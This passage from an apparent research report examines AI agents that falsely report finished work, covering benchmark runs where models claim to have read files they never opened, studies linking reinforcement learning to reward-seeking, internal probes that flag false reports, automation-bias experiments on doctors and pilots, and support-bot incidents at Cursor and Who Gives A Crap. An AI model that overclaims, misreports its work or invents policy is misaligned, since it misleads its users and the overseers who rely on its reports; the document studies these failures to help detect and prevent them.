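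Suppose a manager receives this report and cannot see the log. The three defects are real and serious, which makes the claim of a full review more believable. The manager delays the release until programmers have fixed them, and then has good reason to think the rest of the code is clean. The release reaches customers with the balance error still in it. A false report can therefore do harm even when its recommendation to delay the release is right.

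In another run of the same task, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can compile a module without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra never opened 85 of the 221. A manager in a hurry could easily take the sentence to mean the agent had reviewed them all.

In a second Claude Opus 5 run, the agent accurately reported how much it had reviewed. It wrote that it had read about 100 files in full and had searched the other 120 or so for particular kinds of error. The manager could then ask someone to read those 120, but that reviewer would not have found the two defects the agent missed, because both were in files the agent had read.

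Smyth and colleagues studied how an agent can read a defect and still miss it. They gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form without noting the change, then approved the proof. In those reports it also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Such a report would pass a check of the log alone, because the log would show that the agent had opened the file.

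### What delegation changes

In another 1,200 runs across six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues tested whether it helps to split a large review among several subagents, so that each has less to read. The prompt required the lead agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade it in the other half.

Delegation made the reviews much more thorough. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often, 93.8% of the time compared with 80.7% without delegation. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all reviews, though not for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 produced 45 misleading reports in 100 runs without subagents and 48 with them.

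This may happen partly because a lead agent relies on its subagents' written results. Each subagent works in its own session, and if its result includes "all files reviewed", the lead agent can copy the claim into its own report without opening any of the files. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks. The manager in the release check would then be relying on a lead agent that also had no first-hand knowledge of whether the files were read.

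Some lead agents do check their subagents' work. In one release check, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents and wrote that it had verified every serious finding against the source. The subagents had read every file, so the report was accurate. But checking the findings would not have revealed a skipped file, because an unopened file produces no findings. The lead agent would have to compare the list of files with the subagents' logs to notice one.

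The experiment doesn't show that unchecked relaying caused the higher rate of misleading reports. With subagents, the average share of files opened also rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and an agent may be less likely to mention three unopened files than sixty.

The instructions may matter as much as the subagents. Claude Opus 5 left files unopened in 61 of 100 ordinary runs, but in 28 of 100 when the prompt forbade subagents and told it to do all of the work itself. Since it had used no subagents in the ordinary runs either, the most likely explanation is that it treated "all of the work" as a request to be thorough.

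### Does training reward the appearance of success?

Companies train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this process may reward agents for appearing to have finished. An agent that reports success on a short task has usually done the work. Reviewing 500 files takes far longer, but claiming to have reviewed them takes no more effort than before. A grader that sees only the final report may score an agent lower for honestly admitting a gap than for falsely claiming the work is complete. Graders also often give one score to a whole attempt, so training can reinforce a false sentence along with the good work around it.

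Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks were so short that agents always finished them, training would not have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. The difference would appear only when someone assigned a longer job. The remedy would then be to train agents on long tasks, whereas the remedy for a grader that can be fooled is to show it the log. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

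OpenAI's experience gives the first one some support. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed false claims by its 2025 model o3 on graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The results are mixed. GPT-5 was trained against deception, and in tests by Guo and colleagues it never concealed that a requested document did not exist. But when its file-reading tool was broken, it failed to report the problem in 62.5% of runs. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Models seem to learn to admit the kinds of failure they were trained on, but learn much less about admitting other kinds.

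A deployer's instructions can add to the problem. Many of the tasks Guo and colleagues wrote required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which leaves no obvious place to write "I could not open the file". When they dropped this requirement for three models, the share of runs with an unreported failure fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but 25–50% of runs still ended without an honest report.

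The most direct evidence about training comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about what it thinks the grader wants. It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developer act alike whenever the two want the same thing. So the researchers changed what the model believed:

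1. They took snapshots of o3 from early and late in a single training run that included no safety training.
2. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse.
3. They gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

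The late snapshot's honesty depended far more than the early snapshot's on what it believed the grader rewarded. The late snapshot broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

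This supports one part of the proposed cause, since the model gave more weight to the grader's wishes as training went on. It doesn't show that real graders reward false reports, or that the same tendency leads an agent to claim it read 221 files. Højmark and colleagues also note that they studied one training run and mostly short tasks, and that training on invented documents could have changed more than the model's beliefs. The 9% figure is encouraging for anyone who wants to build graders that check reports against logs. But a model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest when it thinks no one is grading.

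### What programmers notice in practice

Benchmarks can't show how often coding agents misreport their work in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents from 1,639 projects. In these sessions, a language model found 16,118 episodes where the programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes the agent had misreported its work, typically by declaring something finished or working when it wasn't.

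That comes to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each had occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would have contained one, far below the OverclaimBench rate. The rate is lower partly because most everyday sessions are not reviews of hundreds of files, and partly because Tang and colleagues counted only the failures that programmers objected to, which leaves out the false reports that programmers believed. Among episodes of any kind that the record showed had been resolved, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in only 3%.

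Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so programmers were not necessarily seeing more false reports. The growth may reflect a change in how people used agents. Misreporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes with agents that run in a command-line terminal, compared with 20.36% for agents built into a code editor, and the terminal sessions came mostly from the later months. The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

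### What the companies report

AI companies now test for false claims of completion themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour, but also reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than previous ones to falsely claim it has completed a task, although it did slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall.

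The improvement in Mythos 5.1 may well be real, but an audit score is a poor guide to how a model will report a long review. When Opus 5 was released, it had the best audit result of any Anthropic model, but it falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs.

### Detecting a false report from inside the model

Xu and colleagues tried to detect false reports from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their system, MCAIR, uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognize activation patterns that tend to precede a false claim of completion. It combines activations from the agent's first step, its last few steps and the final report. On three open models, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best judge model that read the agent's log. The probe's risk score was often high well before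 the agent wrote its report.

When the score passes a threshold, MCAIR interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether the evidence supports its claims. With neutral instructions, this cut the share of false reports from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B and from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B. Telling the agents to report their failures alone cut the rates to 37.7% and 33.1%, and combining the two methods cut them to 14.0% and 9.8%.

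These models are small. Xu and colleagues took their failing tasks from Guo and colleagues, so the agents faced broken tools and missing files. All of the false reports in the data came from impossible tasks, while many of the honest ones came from tasks that the agent could finish. The probe may therefore have learned partly to recognise an impossible task, which would be of little use in a long review where every file is available. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

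Unopened files are easier to catch. Anyone with the agent's log can run the line-matching test that Smyth and colleagues used and attach the list of unopened files to the report. With that list, the manager in the release check would have seen 46 filenames beneath the claim that the agent had read all 221.

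## Experiments on people who rely on automated aids

A list of 46 unopened files would help the manager in the release check only if the manager read and acted on it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people treat the output of automated aids, first in cockpits and later in hospitals. In the most recent experiments, the aid is a language model and the people are mostly doctors.

### Doctors who receive wrong answers

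Automation bias affects even people trained in how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

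Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error and some physicians never looked at the advice. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may exist because the second group got less help, rather than because errors misled physicians who would have been right on their own.

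Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first recorded their own answer, then saw one from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them, and could change theirs. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with the physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or about a third.

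Harm of this kind may be rarer in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI output to their cost in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. The main reason is that the model was rarely wrong. It made 120 wrong predictions, so pathologists came to harm from about one in ten of them. (The true rate of giving up a right answer is probably higher, since some of the 120 were cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.)

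The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments in real consultations. The researchers could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians would do with a wrong assessment.

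### Omission and commission errors

People who use an automated aid can make two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. A *commission error* is following the aid when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The distinction comes from research on pilots, and *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports its best-known test. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half relied on the instruments alone. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it performed far better than the students with it, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000).

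A false confirmation can cause either error. A customer who hears that a refund has gone through, and never notices that the money hasn't arrived, makes an omission error. A customer who sees that the money is missing but spends it anyway, because the agent said it was there, makes a commission error. (Smyth and colleagues use "omission" for an agent's report that leaves out unread files. Here the person makes the omission, although a report with a gap in it is a good way to cause one.)

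A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large commission errors can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

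| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. The system was a simulation, and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong, so the percentages don't carry over to a hospital. The opening run of correct suggestions is closer to real life, where a customer whose first ten refunds arrived on time has good reason to believe the eleventh confirmation.

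People may also be wrong about whether they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. An employee who recalls seeing a refund in the system may therefore never have seen one, and surveys that ask people how often they check may be unreliable for the same reason.

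### Why people skip the check

One explanation is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people stop monitoring an automated system when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. A support worker who has to approve an agent's message while handling three chats is in much the same position as a pilot watching several instruments.

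A second explanation, from Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, as this explanation predicts. Checking an agent's work can be very tedious. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined the logs of 96 tasks that agents had carried out on websites. The average log had about twelve steps, only three of which were needed to verify the answer. To find those three, a user has to read through the others, which were mostly failed attempts, dead ends and page loading.

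Checking a confirmation is worthwhile only if it saves more, on average, than it costs. Suppose an agent confirms a $50 refund, and 1% of its confirmations are false. Checking takes the customer five minutes, which they value at $2, and always catches a false confirmation in time to recover the money. The check then saves an average of 50 cents (1% of $50), so it makes sense for the customer to skip it, though the law may still expect them to check. Checking becomes worthwhile when more than 4% of confirmations are false. The rough estimate for Advani's airline and retail agents was one in ten. At that rate, the check would save $5 on average, and the customer should make it.

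Suppose the company sends 100,000 of these confirmations and 1% are false. Customers would lose a total of $50,000 on the 1,000 false ones. If every customer checked, they would spend $200,000 worth of time to avoid that loss. The company can instead have a program look up each refund in its own database, which would cost $1,000 at one cent per lookup. The company should therefore do the checking, because it isn't worth each customer's time.

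The calculation also assumes that whoever skips the check bears the loss. An employee who forwards an agent's confirmation without checking it saves $2 worth of time, while the customer stands to lose the $50. Even if one confirmation in ten is false, the employee benefits from skipping the check unless someone holds them responsible for the result.

Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause, and so the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, but these don't address every reason why people follow a faulty aid. Training can't do much, for example, for someone who skips a check because it takes too long. The physicians in Pakistan had all taken the course, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

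### Explanations

Explanations may not help people notice when an AI is wrong, even though a bad argument is often easier to spot than a bad conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

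Experiments with agents suggest a reason. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the finished work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether its answers to research questions were correct. Each answer came with one of three summaries:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
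- a short text with links to screenshots
- a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

When the answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The three summaries were used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mainly shows the agent's plan, and an agent can make a mistake while carrying out a sensible plan. AI judges that take a long series of actions as a sign of success make a similar mistake.

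### Citations

Citations can raise trust even if they have nothing to do with the answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people asked questions and received a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check and may have been more doubtful to begin with. Still, citations can clearly persuade people who don't read them, and a reservation number in a false confirmation probably works the same way.

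Even people who open the source can accept a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to look at each of CORA's citations and rate whether it supported the answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 decisions if they thought a citation supported it, and in 17 of 50 if they did not. But when CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if they thought a citation supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

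These are small numbers, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing citations, so the wrong answers that had them may also have been more plausible. Still, the physicians had read the evidence before they gave up a correct answer, so the advice to "check the sources" has limits. Checking works best when the source can settle the question, as a hotel's booking system can, but a medical article often can't settle which of two diagnoses fits a patient.

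### Stated uncertainty

An agent could also tell people which parts of its work are doubtful. The checklist in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did some of this, and one participant preferred it because it showed what the agent could not find, so the researchers built a new display around it. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked an unknown outcome, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the agent's ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong.

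Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught no more errors with the new one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

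The new display made participants more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 with the log. The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. A question mark can warn people only about doubts that appear in the agent's record, and the record behind a false confirmation often contains none.

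### Forced pauses and easier checks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that designers try *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people stop and think before they accept an answer, but they did not test any. Chanda and colleagues built such a pause into their study by having physicians commit to their own answer before they saw CORA's. The physicians still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. No comparison group saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell how many they would have given up without the pause. A pause would probably help a customer less, because thinking longer about a refund doesn't reveal whether it happened.

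If people skip checks because checking takes effort, another remedy is to make checking easier. Zhang, Hwang and Nam built a tool, HANSEL, that finds the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. If a user asks for the cheapest student flat in Detroit and the agent searches the wrong city, the user can see the mistake immediately and correct the search there. In a study with 14 participants, HANSEL reduced the time and effort needed to verify an agent's work.

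That comparison covers only tasks that participants completed correctly, so it shows that checking became faster, not that people caught more errors. The tool also depends on a language model to choose the pages. In tests, it found about 86% of the relevant pages, and users may not look for what is missing if the evidence seems complete.

### Employees who pass errors to customers

Many companies have an employee approve an agent's work before it reaches a customer. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on this arrangement, in which 1,370 participants played employees checking AI drafts. The researchers planted errors in the drafts and gave participants the correct information to check them against. In one experiment, a customer who wanted a refund had mentioned a missing charger, but the AI's report to the finance department left it out. In another, a technician's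 report suggested that a television might have an internal defect, but the AI's letter blamed the power supply in the customer's home and ignored the warranty.

Le and Kunz conclude that low accountability makes employees complacent, and that complacent employees approve more errors. Some participants read that they had to verify the AI's work thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check would do and that no manager would review it. In an experiment with social media posts for a clothing shop, each extra point on the complacency scale raised by about 75% the odds that a participant would approve a post wrongly advertising 24-hour opening.

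The evidence is weaker than it first appears because Le and Kunz based their main analysis on how accountable participants felt, not on the instructions they were randomly assigned. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their manager tells them. In the social media experiment, feeling accountable also had no direct link with rejecting false posts once the analysis controlled for complacency.

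Similarly, telling the pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but the pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. So a company policy that makes employees responsible for the agent's messages may not change much by itself.

Working conditions seem to matter too. In the refund experiment, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the refund procedure was complicated and the participant had several other urgent tasks, as the limited-attention account predicts. In a scheduling experiment, complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's work when their task was part of a team's, but not when they worked alone. Those in teams may have assumed that someone else would check.

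In the experiment with the television, complacent participants were more prone than others to accept wrong output when the company judged them on whether they had followed the procedure, but not when it judged them on the result. This suggests that a manager could judge employees who handle refunds on whether the customer received the money, rather than on whether they ticked a box marked "reviewed".

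In one of the six experiments, 160 retail workers checked an AI summary of customer reviews. The summary included a claim that customers liked the colour options, though no review mentioned colours. Workers with long careers in retail were no less complacent than newcomers.

### Reports of finished work

In nearly all of these experiments, the person could check the advice. A radiologist can look at the mammogram, and Le and Kunz gave their participants the correct information. But the traveller who reads "your room is booked" has nothing to compare it with. Strictly speaking, cancelling the fallback room is then not a commission error, because the traveller has no contrary evidence to ignore.

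This difference probably makes false confirmations more believable than bad advice. The physicians who resisted CORA's wrong answers had right answers of their own, and the traveller has none. But a confirmation is easier to check than advice for anyone who tries, because one call to the hotel gives a definite answer and takes no expertise.

A few studies have looked at how people treat agents' reports of their own work. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, and one task was to add a pizza to an online shopping cart. One participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have caught this false success by looking at the cart in the browser.

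Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, but was "just gonna trust it". The participants were in a study of how people oversee an agent, so they were probably more attentive than they would be at home.

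Experienced users seem to recognise the problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 frequent users of agents to rate a selection of them. Users considered false reports of actions both serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 kinds, they generally expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to spot.

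Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and their ratings are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't measure how often anyone misses a false report. But they suggest that people who use agents every day don't expect to catch a false report easily. One participant routinely reviewed the code changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

Records of real work show how often a programmer would need that habit. Yang and colleagues examined one report by a coding agent from each of 435 randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. When users challenged such claims, the median case took three more messages from the user and between five and six minutes of the agent's time to sort out, but one case in ten took more than half an hour. These figures, too, leave out the false reports that nobody challenged.

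There is little research on this question. For each of their 23 failures, Mittal and colleagues looked for signs of an active research field, such as influential papers, surveys, benchmarks and workshops. Of the 214 they found, only 20 concerned agents acting on a user's behalf, though their search surely missed some. None of the studies described here gave ordinary customers a false confirmation and counted how many checked it. Researchers could easily run such an experiment by confirming a booking that does not exist, including a link to the real booking record, and counting how many people open the link before they cancel their other room.

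## Support agents at Cursor and Who Gives A Crap

In April 2025, a support agent at Cursor, an AI coding tool, told a customer about a rule that did not exist. In July 2026, news reports said that a support agent at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, had confirmed a wrong price. Both agents gave false assurances about a fact or policy rather than falsely reporting an action.

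### The one-device rule

In the spring of 2025, Cursor began logging people out when they moved from one computer to another. In the week of 14 April, a user who posts on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven emailed the company to ask about it. "Sam", an AI agent, soon replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". The user did not suspect that Sam was an AI, according to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a repost of Ars Technica's report. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, adds that the email described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

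The story went up on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Readers took it as official confirmation that the policy had changed. Many programmers use one computer at work and another at home, so the rule would have disrupted their day. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) quotes a user who ran ten machines at once, did not want ten subscriptions and was "cancelling today". BrokenToasterOven said they were leaving too.

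The company replied on Reddit three hours later. "We have no such policy," wrote Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces his statement. He said that customers could use Cursor on multiple machines and that an AI support bot had given an incorrect response. He also said the company had changed how it secured sessions (the records that keep a device logged in) and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts.

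Truell apologised again on Hacker News and said that the company now labelled AI responses to support emails. The company also refunded the user, according to *An AI customer service chatbot made up* (2025). The label tells customers that an AI wrote the response, which may still be false.

### What caused the logouts

Truell eventually attributed the logouts to the security change, and users on Cursor's forum worked out some of the details. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, a user described logging in once on a Windows computer, finding more than ten new sessions in the account settings, and being logged out on another device at the same moment. Another user replied that Cursor version 0.48.9 created more than ten sessions at each login, while version 0.48.7 created one, and that going back to the older version solved the problem.

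A user in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices* reached the same conclusion, and reported that the faulty versions could keep only one of two Cursor windows logged in on the same computer, which a one-device rule can't explain. But BrokenToasterOven had seen one machine lose its login whenever another logged in, so the false explanation of a one-device rule fitted everything that user could see.

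It also gave customers more reason to cancel. A customer who thought the logouts were a bug could report them, try an older version or wait for a fix, but those steps would seem pointless to anyone who believed the logouts were company policy.

### How much of the rule was invented

Forum posts suggest that Sam's policy was more like a garbled version of advice the company's customers were already getting, although most reports describe it as made up from nothing.

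In *Unable to login*, a user with two computers was running a version of Cursor built in late February 2025, so the exchange probably took place some weeks before Sam's email. A reply advised the user not to use the account on both computers at once. The user concluded that Cursor restricted customers to one device, and complained that the payment page should say so in bold. A reply in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account* said that two or three devices were fine, but that simultaneous use "isn't currently working" and might lead to restrictions on the account. In the auto-logout thread, a reply in the company's voice said it was true that customers could use Cursor on only one machine at a time, then blamed the logouts on unintended side effects of the company's changes.

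Sam's statement was still false. Customers could install Cursor on several computers, and the logouts were a fault. But "one machine at a time" is close to "one device per subscription", and an agent given the first phrase could easily have produced the second. This is a guess, because nobody has published the documents or instructions that Sam used.

Truell's correction didn't clear up the difference either. "Free to use Cursor on multiple machines" could mean at the same time or one after another, and the customer running ten machines at once needed to know which. Some months later, v-machine asked about the policy in *macOs with virtualized Fedora* and was told to use the account on one machine at a time. According to an answer in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, simultaneous use was technically possible, but the system might treat it as abuse.

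A company can check an agent's statement about a refund or a booking against a database. Cursor doesn't seem to have had anything equivalent for its device rule. To check statements about a policy, a company first has to write the policy down in one place, clearly enough that two employees would give the same answer.

### Readers who never wrote to Sam

Most of the people angry about the policy had no contact with the agent. They read a post by a customer who had quoted the company's email accurately and in good faith. Many had been logged out themselves, and they found the post more convincing because it explained why, though their logouts were evidence only of a fault.

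A busy discussion can also make one source look like many. The people who complained on Reddit about the new rule may all have been relying on a single email, but a reader who sees many complaints may assume that at least some of those people heard about the rule separately. Goldman writes of customers, plural, getting the answer from Sam, while the other accounts describe one exchange, so it isn't clear how many people the agent misled directly.

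The number who cancelled is also unknown. Fisher reports that many Reddit users announced cancellations, while the Ukrainian news site dev.ua reports several. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records only that the incident "reportedly" led to cancellations. Some users who announced a cancellation may not have followed through, and Sam was not the only reason to leave. In the early posts of *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, users who did not mention Sam were already considering switching to another product because of the logouts and a forum reply against using several devices at once.

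Cursor kept growing anyway. Nolan (2025) reports in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* that by December the company was worth $29 billion and had an AI help desk handling 80% of its employees' support tickets. Outsiders wouldn't notice a few hundred lost subscriptions at a company of that size.

### A wrong price, confirmed

The Who Gives A Crap incident began with an ordinary price rise. Simon Griffiths, a co-founder, emailed subscribers that prices would go up by "a few dollars" because of rising costs. One customer instead received an email saying that their bamboo toilet paper would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24 rolls. The "24" was a typo, and the new price was for the same 48 rolls.

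| | Price | Rolls | Price per roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | $66.00 | 48 | $1.38 |
| New price | $69.50 | 48 | $1.45 |
| New price in the email | $69.50 | 24 | $2.90 |

The customer wrote back to question the increase. An AI agent wrote the reply, which came from the "Customer Happiness Team". The reply confirmed that the subscription "will indeed be changing" to 24 rolls at $69.50, apologised for "unclear messaging" and said the company was always striving to be transparent.

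The Australian business news site SmartCompany first reported the story. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises its report and the company's response. A spokesperson confirmed the typo and said that the company had "immediately shut down" the agent and sent the customer a "correcting email". The company was still deciding what role AI should have in customer support. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* also quotes the spokesperson as saying that the company had found and corrected the root cause, but neither account explains what it was.

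CXM's headline has the agent refusing to back down, while the article blames an agent that "would rather agree with someone than admit it isn't sure". These descriptions don't fit together well, because the customer doubted the price, and an agent eager to agree would have been more likely to suggest that the email was wrong. A simpler explanation is that the agent had only the price in the faulty email. The customer had replied to that email, so its figures were probably in the text the agent received. University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026), an article about a supermarket's chatbot, notes that language models don't know current prices unless someone connects them to a live database. It is not publicly known whether Who Gives A Crap had done so.

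### Why the second message was not a check

The customer asked the company, as anyone would advise. The answer made the wrong price more believable because someone appeared to have checked it.

How useful a confirmation is depends on whether the reply would have been different if the first message had been wrong. Suppose the customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a typo in the price. In 100 such cases, 50 would have a typo. An employee who looks up the price and catches nine in ten typos will confirm the 50 correct prices and 5 wrong ones, so after a "yes" the chance of a typo is 5 in 55, or about 9%. An agent that repeats the figures in the email will confirm all 100, so after its "yes" the chance is still 50%. The customer receives the same reply in both cases and can't tell whether the sender looked up the price.

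The apology for "unclear messaging" made this worse, because the writer seemed to have compared the email with what the company meant and found that the wording was poor but the numbers were right.

A careless check against Griffiths's announcement would have missed the error too. The charge rises by $3.50 in both versions, which is indeed a few dollars, and only the number of rolls is wrong. Looking up the customer's order would have exposed the error, as would a rule that sends any reply about a price to a person if the price per roll has risen by more than, say, 30%.

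Mitchell notes that some vendors have a second AI agent scan each reply before it goes to the customer. But a second agent that reads only the same email thread will find that the reply matches the email and let it through. CXM's more useful advice is that the agent should check the source system again when a customer disputes a stated fact, and hand the conversation to a person if it can't.

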